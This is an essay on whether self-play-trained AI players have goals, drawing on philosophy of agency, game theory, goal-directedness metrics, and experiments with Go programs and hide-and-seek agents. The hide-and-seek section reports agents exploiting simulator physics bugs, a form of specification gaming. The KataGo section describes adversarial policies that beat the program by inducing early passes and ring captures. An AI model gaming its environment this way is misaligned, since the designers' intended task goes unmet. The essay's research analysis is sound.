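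The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why high reward does not show which motive a system has. A system can behave in the most highly rewarded way because it seeks reward, because it seeks later influence and knows that reward leads to it, or because it has a set of narrow motives that together cover every training task. Training on behaviour alone cannot distinguish between these motives, so the outcome also depends on the network's starting point and on which motives are simplest for it to represent. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model leaves out a system's own reflection on its motives.

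Turner's prediction about what systems will want now looks doubtful for some language models, but the logical point holds. A trained player's loss does not settle what it pursues, so somebody has to investigate.

### The same formula with different opponents

In joint training, the formula for a player's loss stays the same while the behaviour it rewards changes. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if the coins agree, shows this in a line. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's average payoff is

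(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

and its slope in p is 2(2q − 1). Against an opponent that shows heads 70 percent of the time, the slope is 0.8 and training makes heads more likely. If the opponent drops to 30 percent, the slope is −0.8 and the same formula makes heads less likely. Balduzzi and colleagues express this by treating a symmetric zero-sum game as a function that turns each opponent into an objective.

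As a description of a player's goal, "minimize the loss" is ambiguous. It could mean doing well against any opponent, or doing what worked against the opponents the player met in training. Changing opponents favour the broader goal in one respect, because they separate winning from what usually accompanies it. Weak chess players leave their queens undefended, so taking the queen and winning go together against them. Stronger players offer the queen as bait. A network that always takes it then starts to lose, and the updates weaken the habit, which would not have happened if the opponent had stayed the same.

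*The behavioral selection model* similarly argues that narrow motives in general fail in situations they do not cover, and that each failure shifts influence towards motives that apply more widely. In self-play, though, every opponent comes from the same training run. Training never corrects a habit that would fail only against strategies that don't arise in that run, so a player can look as if it aims to win while it relies on how those opponents tend to play. Later experiments on trained players test this weakness.

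Cyclic games limit the argument further. As training moves through rock, paper and scissors, it consistently rewards only beating the opponent's current choice. A network that has to choose without seeing that choice cannot act on that aim. Instead, at any moment it has a tendency suited to its most recent opponent.

### One network in both seats

Self-play appears to give a network contradictory goals, because the network plays both White and Black in the same game and a win for one side is a loss for the other.

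The usual way of building such programs removes the contradiction. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it for chess. The position is a pair (x, y), where x records one player's pieces and y the other's. When the second player moves, the program gives the network (y, x) instead. The moving player's pieces are always in the same place, so the network can use a single policy for both colours. With language models, the prompt can provide the same information in words. In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a single model acts as both players, and an instruction at the start specifies which one it is. In *SPIRAL* (2025), the two players take turns, and at the end one receives a reward R and the other −R.

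If such a network has an aim, it is "my side wins", where "my" refers to whichever seat the network occupies. Two human chess players have the same aim in this sense, although only one can achieve it. The aim would be contradictory only if it required both sides to win the same game. An aim that ignored the seats, such as "White wins", would make the network lose on purpose as Black, and training would work against that aim in half of the games. An average payoff of zero against its own copy does not make the network indifferent to the result, because it can still choose the best moves for whichever seat it occupies.

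Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that a network learns nothing about strategy from its rewards if training scores the same output once as the first player's and once as the second player's, then pools the two rewards. If r is the first player's reward and g is the change that would make the output more likely, the first score contributes r·g and the second −r·g, which always sum to zero. To avoid this, Nie and colleagues have the model propose strategies for both players at once and reward it for coming close to a Nash equilibrium, which replaces two opposed payoffs with one objective.

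The numbers used in self-play updates also illustrate Turner's argument. Many games favour whoever moves first, so *Breaking the Impasse* subtracts each seat's average result before updating. If the first player wins 60 percent of games and none are drawn, the averages are 0.2 and −0.2. A win then counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second, though both have simply won. *GameSmith* (2026) goes further and gives each decision the value

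A = R − b − λV(s),

where b is the expected result from that seat, V(s) estimates how good the current position is for the player about to move, and λ is a fixed weight. With b = 0 and λ = 0.5, a win counts as 0.6 for a decision taken in a good position (V = 0.8) and as 1.4 for one taken in a bad position (V = −0.8). A network that wanted large values of A would get itself into trouble and then win. Training does not encourage this, because the moves that led into trouble have their own values, based on the positions in which the network chose them. Subtracting a quantity that does not depend on the current action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The number that drives the update is thus a poor guide to what the update produces, and winning is a much better one.

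### Organisms and natural selection

Evolutionary biologists face a similar choice about where to put goals. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two approaches. Type 1 thinking treats an evolved organism as an agent with goals, as biologists do when they say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. Type 2 thinking treats natural selection itself as the agent, as biologists sometimes do when they say that nature chooses the best traits. Veit explains in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021) that Okasha considers type 1 often useful and type 2 more likely to mislead. Veit agrees, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended type 2.

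Type 1 thinking about joint training attributes goals to the trained players, while type 2 thinking attributes a goal to the process that produced them. If the distinction holds here, finding that the process has no objective doesn't affect whether the players have goals.

Okasha accepts type 1 thinking only where there is unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, normally the organism's own fitness. Some plants partly lack this unity because genes in their mitochondria stop them from making pollen. This helps the genes because plants generally pass mitochondria on through seeds. Okasha holds that male sterility can be a goal of the genes but not of the plant.

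Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that almost no organism would pass a strict version of the test, since conflicts among genes are common. People also pursue conflicting aims without ceasing to be agents. Unity comes in degrees, and a biologist could just as well say that the plant tolerates its sterility. A conflict between genes also doesn't force us to treat genes as agents. Some fire-ant workers kill queens that lack a particular gene variant. We can describe this as the variant eliminating its competitor, or as the workers detecting and killing certain queens. Wilson also finds Okasha stricter about groups than about genes, since selfish members can disqualify a group, while a gene seems to qualify merely because its only task is to outcompete its rivals.

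Unity of purpose is a useful test for players if it allows for degrees. A chess network's skills as White and as Black both developed because they helped the side to move, so playing both sides does not divide its purpose. Changing opponents may divide it, because a network can keep habits it learned against one opponent that hurt it against the next. A zero-sum pair such as a generator and discriminator has much less unity, because training shaped the generator to increase the discriminator's errors and the discriminator to reduce them. An actor and critic come closer to unity, because the critic's accurate predictions help the actor earn reward.

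Biologists disagree about whether theory guarantees that organisms behave like fitness maximizers. Veit reports that Andy Gardner thinks a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher identifies the individual organism as the agent and its fitness as the goal. Okasha replies that Gardner reads his own agenda into Fisher. According to Wilson, Okasha finds no general theoretical reason to believe that natural selection maximizes fitness, and concludes that biologists must show case by case that a trait is an adaptation.

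### Hawks and doves

A standard model from evolutionary game theory shows why we should consider the process separately from the players it produces. Two animals meet over a resource worth V = 2. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury subtracts C = 4 from its payoff. A dove displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. Two doves get 1 each on average.

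| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Payoff to a dove | 0 | 1 |

These payoffs determine how many offspring each type leaves. If hawks make up a fraction p of the population, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 3p and a dove's is 1 − p. A few hawks among doves get almost 2 while the doves get about 1, so hawks spread. Their advantage, 1 − 2p, shrinks as they become more common and reaches zero when they are half of the population.

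The average payoff in the whole population is

p(2 − 3p) + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p².

If nearly all the animals start as doves, selection lowers the average payoff at every step, from 1 to 0.5 when half are hawks, although each step favours the type that is doing better at the time. If nearly all start as hawks, the same process raises the average from −1 to 0.5. Since the process can lower the average payoff, it is clearly not maximizing the common good.

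Each animal nevertheless behaves in an organized way. A hawk fights for the resource, and a dove displays for it while avoiding injury. Biologists can explain each strategy by how it benefits the animal that uses it, without supposing that a population with costly fights was the goal of selection.

The example supports the claim that a process can produce goal-directed things without serving any goal that those things share. It does not show that selection lacks an objective of any kind, because selection steadily raises the chance that two randomly chosen animals are of different types, 2p(1 − p), to its maximum of one half. This chance is another potential that measures nobody's benefit, since no animal gains from the mixture itself.

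### How motivations might form among many players

None of this explains which goals training with many players would produce. Much of what such players learn depends more on the other players than on the environment or the loss formula. Bluffing, for example, works only when opponents sometimes believe it. One hypothesis based on this dependence is that the motives that last would be those that many different situations reinforce and few weaken.

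Some of these could be motives that nobody intended. If one group of systems learns to build towers and another learns to take them down, their tasks are opposites, but levers, pulleys and teamwork help with both. Training on both tasks would therefore not cancel an interest in acquiring tools. The same could happen in a board game, where a win for White is a loss for Black but both benefit from controlling the centre.

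The order in which abilities appear may matter too. Animals probably had simple attractions and aversions long before any could plan. An animal that predicted a predator's leap perfectly but had no inclination to avoid it would leave few descendants. If training follows the same order, early reflexes could become the aims that later planning serves. They might then be hard to remove, or they might be stored in a simple form that is easy to edit. The hypothesis rests mainly on natural history, and its account of how deeply early motives take hold is speculation.

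The comparison with evolution also partly fails. Natural selection works through survival and reproduction, so it favours organisms that preserve themselves and acquire resources. GAN training involves neither survival nor reproduction. It updates a discriminator that performs badly instead of removing it, and does not reward it for staying in existence. The comparison is closer for populations in which losing programs are deleted and winning ones are copied.

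Animals pass on genes but almost nothing they learned in their lifetimes, whereas the next version of a network starts with all the parameters of the last. Animals also act countless times for each small change that selection makes in their lineage, while training can update a network after every game, or several times on the same experience. Reflexes may therefore have less of a head start over learning and planning in networks than they had in animals.

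Designers also choose the update rule, which affects what the network learns. If a network plays hawk with probability p against a frozen copy of itself, the slope of its payoff is 1 − 2p, so self-play leads it to play hawk half the time, the same proportion that selection produces. If designers instead let both copies change together and train on their average payoff, 1 − 2p², the slope is −4p and the network learns to play dove every time.

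## The view that goals are predictive descriptions, and whether they need an objective function

Dennett's followers hold that having a goal means being predictable as something that pursues it. On this view, a system's history and whether its training lowered any single function matter only as far as they affect the predictions. The view makes it easy to ascribe goals to players and to whole systems, and its defenders have had to explain why it does not ascribe them too readily.

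### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to guess its next move. From the physical stance, the player would trace the electricity through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too much work. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that the machine carries them out, but even in 1971 the best programs were too complicated for that. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player works out the best move, given the aims of chess and what the computer can know about the position, and expects the computer to play it. The prediction fails when the program has weaknesses, but it succeeds often enough to be useful.

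*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) concludes that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires really does have them. An obvious objection is that everything would then qualify, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we learn nothing new about the lectern this way, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. By contrast, assuming that a chess computer wants to win rules out most of its legal moves, since perhaps only half a dozen have any merit in a typical position.

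Taking the stance is optional, but Dennett holds that its success is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. If they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed something real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) connects such patterns with compression, and counts a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of events than a list of every detail.

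Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds the stricter condition that a goal description should unite behaviour that no single mechanism accounts for. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Probably no single physiological mechanism unites all this behaviour, but the description "it seeks food" does. A thermostat meets this condition poorly because one mechanism covers everything it does. A strong chess network is more like the animal, since its moves in different positions may have little in common except that they help it to win.

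### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Each description gives some probability to the behaviour that an observer has seen. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

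P(agent | behaviour) = G/(G + D),

where G is the weighted average of these probabilities over the agent descriptions that the observer considers, and D is the same average for device descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. The results below are negative logarithms of G and D, so a lower number means a better description. Each extra point means the behaviour is about 2.7 times less probable under that description.

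| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent over a device by about 940 to one. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also favours an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach. Running in circles favours a device by more than 200 million to one. The observer in this experiment considered only balloons as goals, so this result does not show that a joint training process that circles has no goal. An observer who also considered visiting certain cells in turn as a goal could reach a different conclusion.

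On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, the device description scored 64.5 and the agent description 92.1, where lower is better. When the observer allowed occasional changes, the agent description's score dropped to 30.3, making it the better of the two. An observer faces the same choice of assumptions with a self-play network whose target changes with its opponents. If the target stays the same for many moves, describing the network as pursuing one goal after another can predict a lot. If the target changes at every move, the observer has to infer each goal from the same behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain.

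On this approach, even a frozen network can be an agent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, contains a policy network that plays well by reacting to the board, without any search. A mechanical description of the network requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. Kenton and colleagues generally deny that a frozen policy is an agent, so the two approaches disagree about most trained players.

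Whether a system is better described as an agent or a device also depends on the language of the descriptions. If a device can be any computer program, it can be one that contains a goal and a planner. The agent description can then be shorter by at most the length of the planner, so no amount of behaviour could favour it by more than a fixed factor. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing device descriptions for computing time as well as length, which greatly weakens this limit.

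### Measuring how much a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues ask how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it pursues a utility U. For a single decision, their measure is

MEG = the maximum over π′ of E[log π′(a|s) − log(1/n)].

Here a is the system's action in situation s, n is the number of available actions, and E is an average over what the system does. Each policy π′ models something that pursues U with a certain degree of competence, and is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) measures how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actions than a guess that gives every action equal probability. For a series of decisions, MEG sums the terms for each decision.

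Suppose that a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

e^β/(e^β + e^−β),

where β measures how consistently it pursues the cheese. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is 0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2, or −0.50. For a blind guess it is log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts it perfectly.

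Success is stronger evidence of a goal when it is hard to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region of a grid that counted as the goal, and the best policy's goal-directedness score fell. Similarly, if a chess program beats only opponents who would lose to almost any move, its wins are little evidence that it is trying to win.

The score can also miss goals in games. The safest strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each option a third of the time, and a player that does so scores zero for every goal. An untrained player that chooses at random gets the same score. Changing the game and retraining could tell them apart. In matching pennies, for example, players at equilibrium show heads less often when a match on heads pays more. But their scores for their own payoffs are still zero, because both choices have the same expected payoff against an opponent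 at equilibrium. The evidence of a goal is how play changes between the two games, which a score for a single game doesn't include.

Another of their results is that if a system's actions affect its reward only through whether it completes a task, the system scores at least as high for completing the task as for getting the reward. These scores allow any utility that depends on the variable in question. Behaviour in such a setting cannot show that reward is the real aim and the task only a means to it, which is one reason the dispute over Turner's essay is hard to settle.

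### Goals relative to an observer

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something is an agent always depends on choices by the observer. On its account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal, but an observer must decide how to apply each condition. For example, a person's boundary may or may not include the stick in their hand. A policy that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if that means varying its outputs with its inputs, but not if it means changing the rule that connects them. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations.

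Whether AlphaZero can adapt to new rules of chess depends on where we draw its boundary, since only its search can use the new rules. Some choices of boundary may still be better than others. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the platform as the frame, its speed is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary but suggest that predictive power could guide it, which is close to Dennett's position. They leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim to later work.

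In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that such measurements show only how well a formal model fits a system. One difficulty is that goals can be more or less specific. A chess program that has won every game within 100 moves fits the goal of winning and the goal of winning within 100 moves equally well, and we could invent any number of similar goals.

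Another difficulty is that agents interact. Suppose two mice want the same cheese and one walks away from it. The other cannot tell whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell unless it knows how the first mouse decides, and the first mouse's best decision depends in turn on the second. MEG models a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilities. Game-theoretic methods can represent the mutual dependence, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

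The problem of interaction is serious for players still learning against each other, but milder for a trained player with a frozen opponent, because the opponent's policy can count as part of the surroundings. The problem of specificity affects all science, since any finite set of observations fits many laws. Experimenters can still rule out variants one by one. For example, they could start the chess program in a position where winning takes more than 100 moves and see whether it still plays to win.

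Rajcic and Søgaard still see a use for these measures. They recommend watching AI agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence, without assuming that goals inside the agents cause such features.

### The reply that mechanisms settle the matter

A realist about goals can reply that the observer's choices seem important only because behavioural methods ignore the best evidence, which is the system's mechanism. Suppose two chess programs have made identical moves in every game so far, one by planning and the other by looking up moves in a memorized table. They will behave differently as soon as they meet a position the table doesn't cover. Someone who understands their mechanisms can tell them apart before then, whereas a description that merely fits past behaviour gives no reason to expect it will keep fitting.

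MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that reverse-engineering a network could show which outcomes it pursues even when circumstances change, but they consider behavioural methods more practical for now. Dennett also holds that behaviour can reveal something about internal organization, because rich behaviour severely limits what that organization can be. A simple thermostat's control unit would work just as well connected to a water tank or a train, so its internal states are barely about temperature. Each ability we add, such as seeing people shiver, knowing some geography or buying its own fuel, reduces the number of other jobs it could do without a change in its internal structure.

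Rajcic and Søgaard object that very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so a method that detects one may miss another. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system, as when a mouse that searches for cheese represents it only as something yellow. To test whether goals are visible inside networks, the researchers trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that networks do not directly encode goals.

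This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A network's weights determine everything it does, so an experimenter could probably identify its task by running it on examples of both tasks. The experiment shows that aims can be hard to read from raw weights, but it doesn't show that the weights leave those aims undetermined. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera examine a network's activations, the values it computes as it runs, instead of its weights. They compare networks trained with sparse and dense feedback, and treat sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. Their definition still relies on the intentional stance, so looking inside a system does not by itself make someone a realist.

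The yellow-seeking mouse is also a problem for the realist. Even with a complete map of its brain, we would have to ask what the mouse would do if it found yellow soap. The mechanism is relevant because we can use it to predict the answer before anyone runs the experiment. So a realist and a follower of Dennett can agree about what counts as evidence and still disagree about what a goal is.

### A direction without a potential

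If goals are predictive descriptions, the lack of a potential does not immediately rule them out. A simple case is the circling game with a small penalty on each player's own number, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as a minimal example of a smooth market:

π₁ = w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₁² and π₂ = −w₁w₂ − (ε/2)w₂².

Here ε is a small positive number. If each player follows its own gradient, w₁ changes at the rate w₂ − εw₁, and w₂ at the rate −w₁ − εw₂. The cross-derivatives are 1 and −1, so the game has no potential. But the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

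2w₁(w₂ − εw₁) + 2w₂(−w₁ − εw₂) = −2ε(w₁² + w₂²),

which is negative everywhere except at the origin itself. The distance therefore shrinks as e^(−εt) from any starting point. With ε = 0.1, it halves about every 6.9 units of time, during which the pair goes around the origin slightly more than once. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the game behaves almost the same when one player learns at an eighth of the other's speed. (With finite steps at equal speeds, the pair still spirals inward as long as the step size is below about 0.2.)

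A process has a potential if it always moves in the direction in which some function rises fastest. Steady progress requires only that some function always rises or always falls. In the damped game, the distance from the origin always falls, although most of the motion is around the origin rather than toward it.

The same equations can describe a heating system. Let w₁ be how many degrees too warm a room is, and let w₂ be the heater's output relative to its normal level. Extra output warms the room, and the room loses extra heat at the rate εw₁. A controller lowers the output when the room is too warm and raises it when too cold, while the output drifts back towards normal at the rate εw₂. We can usefully predict this system by saying that it aims to keep the room at the set temperature, even though it has no potential. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) belongs to a research programme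 on "as-if" agency, which studies such simple systems without first deciding whether they are truly agents.

Conversely, a process can have a potential and no goal. A ball rolling slowly downhill through syrup thick enough to keep it from building up speed always moves in the steepest downward direction, so its height with the sign reversed is a potential. Saying that the ball wants to be lower adds nothing to the physics. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about a thrown stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and we can predict the parabola from Newton's laws without attributing wants to the stone.

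A ball rolling down a slope will stop against a board placed squarely across its path, even when a short detour would lead further down. Gradient training of a single network also follows the local slope and can get stuck in the same way. A potential alone is therefore weak evidence of a goal, even in ordinary training, which clearly has an objective.

### Why ascribing goals is cheap

It is just as easy to invent goals for players. The recipe by which Balduzzi and colleagues turn any continuous motion into the joint update of a game treats each parameter as a player. If ξᵢ is the speed of parameter i, which may depend on all the parameters, that player's profit is

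πᵢ(w) = ∫₀^wᵢ ξᵢ(w₁, …, x, …, w_d) dx,

where x takes the place of wᵢ and d is the number of parameters. The slope of πᵢ in wᵢ is exactly ξᵢ, so the parameter moves as if it were following the gradient of its own profit.

The tip of a clock hand of length 1 is at a distance x to the right of the clock's centre and y above it. In suitable units of time, x changes at the rate y and y at the rate −x. The recipe gives x the profit xy and y the profit −xy, which are the profits in the circling game without the penalties. We would learn nothing about clocks by saying that the hand goes around because its horizontal and vertical positions are competing for profit.

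The fact that a player's updates raise its profit therefore doesn't show that it has a goal. A GAN still differs from a clock in an important way, because a programmer writes the GAN's losses first and the training software computes the updates from them. Changing a loss therefore changes what the network does next. The clock's profits are only another way to describe its motion, and nobody can change them without changing the clock.

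Goals for whole systems are no harder to invent than goals for individual players. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything maximizes a constant utility. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, if we allow a utility that rewards exactly those actions. A generator and discriminator that circle forever would then have the joint goal of circling exactly as they do. A critic therefore cannot reject only system-level goals for being too easy to ascribe.

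### What a goal has to predict

Ascribing a goal to a player means something only if we choose the goal before we see the behaviour it should predict, and only if the goal rules out some behaviour that could have occurred. The best tests change the situation so that different goals would lead to different actions, for example by blocking the usual route to the goal, changing the opponents or changing the payoffs.

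The damped game shows how much these tests can reveal. The two players approach the origin when left alone, so we might say that the pair aims to be there. We might also say that it aims for the highest total profit, since the total, −(ε/2)(w₁² + w₂²), rises throughout and reaches its maximum at the origin.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and someone holds w₁ at 1. Then w₂ goes to −10. The second player's own profit predicts this, because with w₁ fixed at 1 the profit is −w₂ − 0.05w₂², which is highest at −10. A pair that wanted to be near the origin would instead bring w₂ to zero, the closest point it could still reach, and so would a pair that wanted the highest total profit. In the heating system, holding w₁ at 1 corresponds to a room that stays one degree too warm whatever the heater does. The controller keeps turning the heater down, as we would expect if its goal were to cool the room.

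Changing a payoff gives a similar result. If the first player's penalty becomes 0.05(w₁ − 1)², which is zero at w₁ = 1, total profit is highest at (1, 0), but the players settle near (0.01, −0.10). In the heating system, this corresponds to mild weather that would make the room one degree too warm if the controller did not reduce the heat. Because it does, the room is only a hundredth of a degree too warm. Both tests count against the goals of reaching the origin and of maximizing total profit. They support ascribing to each player the goal of maximizing its own profit, and to the heating system the goal of a steady temperature. They do not settle whether to ascribe that last goal to the controller or to the system as a whole.

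A single kind of test may not be enough. The ball responds to changed payoffs in the sense that it rolls in a new direction when someone tilts the surface, but it fails when someone blocks its route. Jørgensen and colleagues' minimal requirement for a non-trivial agent is that its policy must differ between at least two settings, which would not exclude everything like the ball.

For a trained player, the most informative change is often a new opponent. Suppose a program has learned to win at a board game by exploiting a mistake that all its training opponents made. If it aims to win, it should look for another way to win when a new opponent avoids the mistake. If it has only learned to exploit the mistake, it will probably keep setting the same trap. Both descriptions fit its training games perfectly. A program that aims to win could still lose to the new opponent because it plays badly,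 so experimenters have to check that it has the skill to win in another way.

Changing the payoffs tests a player's goal only if the player can find out about the change, because Dennett's method ascribes to a system only beliefs that its experience could have given it. If a chess network with frozen weights keeps giving checkmate when checkmate loses, it could want to win and be wrong about how, or it could equally want to give checkmate for its own sake. A language model can read the new rules before the game, so if it understood them and still played for checkmate, that would be evidence against its having the goal of winning.

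## What experiments show about the aims of trained self-play players

In Go, aiming to win and aiming to win by a lot can lead to different moves near the end of a game. Each player scores a point for every place on the board that it occupies or surrounds, and the higher total wins, however small the difference. White also receives a bonus called the komi, usually 7.5 points, because Black moves first. A player that is certain to win can give up points and still achieve its aim if that aim is only to win, but not if it is to win by the largest possible margin.

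### Go programs that give up points

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, report that programs trained like AlphaZero choose worse moves once they are ahead and often win by a small margin. Some of these moves may trade points for safety. Others gain nothing, as when a program's moves reduce its lead from 2.5 points to 0.5.

Morandin and colleagues' own program, SAI, can change its aim without retraining. For each position, its network estimates the player's lead in points, a (including the komi), and a number β that is larger when the result is more certain. The estimated chance of winning with x bonus points is

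1/(1 + e^(−β(a + x))).

If β = 1 and the program leads by 10 points, its chance of winning is 99.995 percent. A careless move that loses three points lowers this only to 99.9 percent, so an ordinary search hardly distinguishes the two positions. SAI's search can instead average the chance of winning over every handicap from zero to ten points. The careless move lowers this average from 93 to 70 percent, so the search avoids it.

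A later paper, *SAI* (2019), tested the program on a small 9×9 board. With the ordinary search, SAI won 97.2 percent of its games as Black against one opponent, with an average score of 17.4 points. One setting that gave weight to the margin raised the average score by 17.3 points, with a win rate of 96.2 percent. Another raised it by 10.6 points but cut the win rate to 70.2 percent. Whether SAI plays to win or to win by a large margin therefore depends on the search as well as the network.

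In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of a predecessor of AlphaZero, to predict the final difference in score instead of the winner on a small Go board. After 1.4 million games against itself, the best version lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it had been clearly ahead in several of them. In even positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its score when it could have settled for a narrow win, and attacked so recklessly that it lost.

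The new payoff can explain some of the overreaching. A gamble that wins by 30 points four times in ten and otherwise loses by 10 averages 6 points, which is better under that payoff than a certain one-point win. But Pasqualini and colleagues describe attacks that made defeat inevitable, and those were bad gambles whether the aim was a higher score or a win. Training also used both measures. The updates taught the network to predict scores, but a new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games. The experiment shows that a different payoff produces a different style of play, but a weak player's mistakes are poor evidence of what it aims for.

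### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained players under a fixed payoff against opponents that kept improving. Teams of one to three hiders played teams of one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders received 1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Players lost points for going too far outside the play area, but no reward depended on what they did with boxes or ramps.

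At first the hiders just ran away. After about 25 million games, they began to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. After 380 million games in total, the seekers discovered that they could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, because the simulation let them push themselves along while standing on the box. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

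Running, building and locking ramps have little in common except that they keep hiders out of sight. Bennett requires this kind of unity for a goal. But further training produced each new strategy, so the sequence of strategies is mainly evidence about the updating process. A hider whose training stopped before the seekers learned to use ramps might have kept building shelters that no longer worked. Evidence about the trained players comes from single games. The walls, boxes and ramps were arranged differently in each game, so a hider could not succeed by repeating a fixed series of movements.

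The players also did things the designers had not intended. Some hiders left the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and players exploited errors in the simulated physics. These tricks fit the aim of staying out of sight better than the aim of playing hide-and-seek as people understand it.

Baker and colleagues then retrained the players on five new tasks. Compared with networks that started from scratch or had trained to explore, the hide-and-seek players learned faster and did better at three:

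- locking a box and returning to the starting place
- locking several boxes in an unknown order
- putting boxes on marked spots

The self-play players did slightly worse than the explorers at counting hidden objects. They learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than networks trained from scratch, but reached the same final reward.

Surprisingly, hiders had no advantage at building shelters. They may have learned to build only as a means of staying out of sight, which the new task did not reward. But the researchers had also reset the last layer of each network, which turns its internal features into actions, so a poor start could be due to a lost skill as easily as to a missing aim.

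Rewards during training are an even poorer measure of progress. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. As with GANs, a player's score depends too much on its opponents to show whether the player has improved.

### KataGo and the opponents it did not train against

An unfamiliar opponent can show whether a player has learned to win or only to beat players like itself. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, trained by playing against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a run of 4.2 million games over 19 days. The network learned to predict the winner, the final score and the owner of each point on the board, so that training could trace its errors to particular areas of the board. Pasqualini and colleagues note that KataGo's search maximizes a mixture of the chance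 of winning and a function of the score, both of which fall when it loses a large group of stones.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained other programs to beat it. These adversaries could query KataGo's network but could not see its parameters. The first adversary, trained with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. When the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

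They then trained a second adversary against the program with this rule. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Amateurs easily beat the same adversary, which completes a cycle, since KataGo beats strong humans. Self-play made KataGo far stronger than people but did not remove this cycle, because its games against itself had not exposed the weakness.

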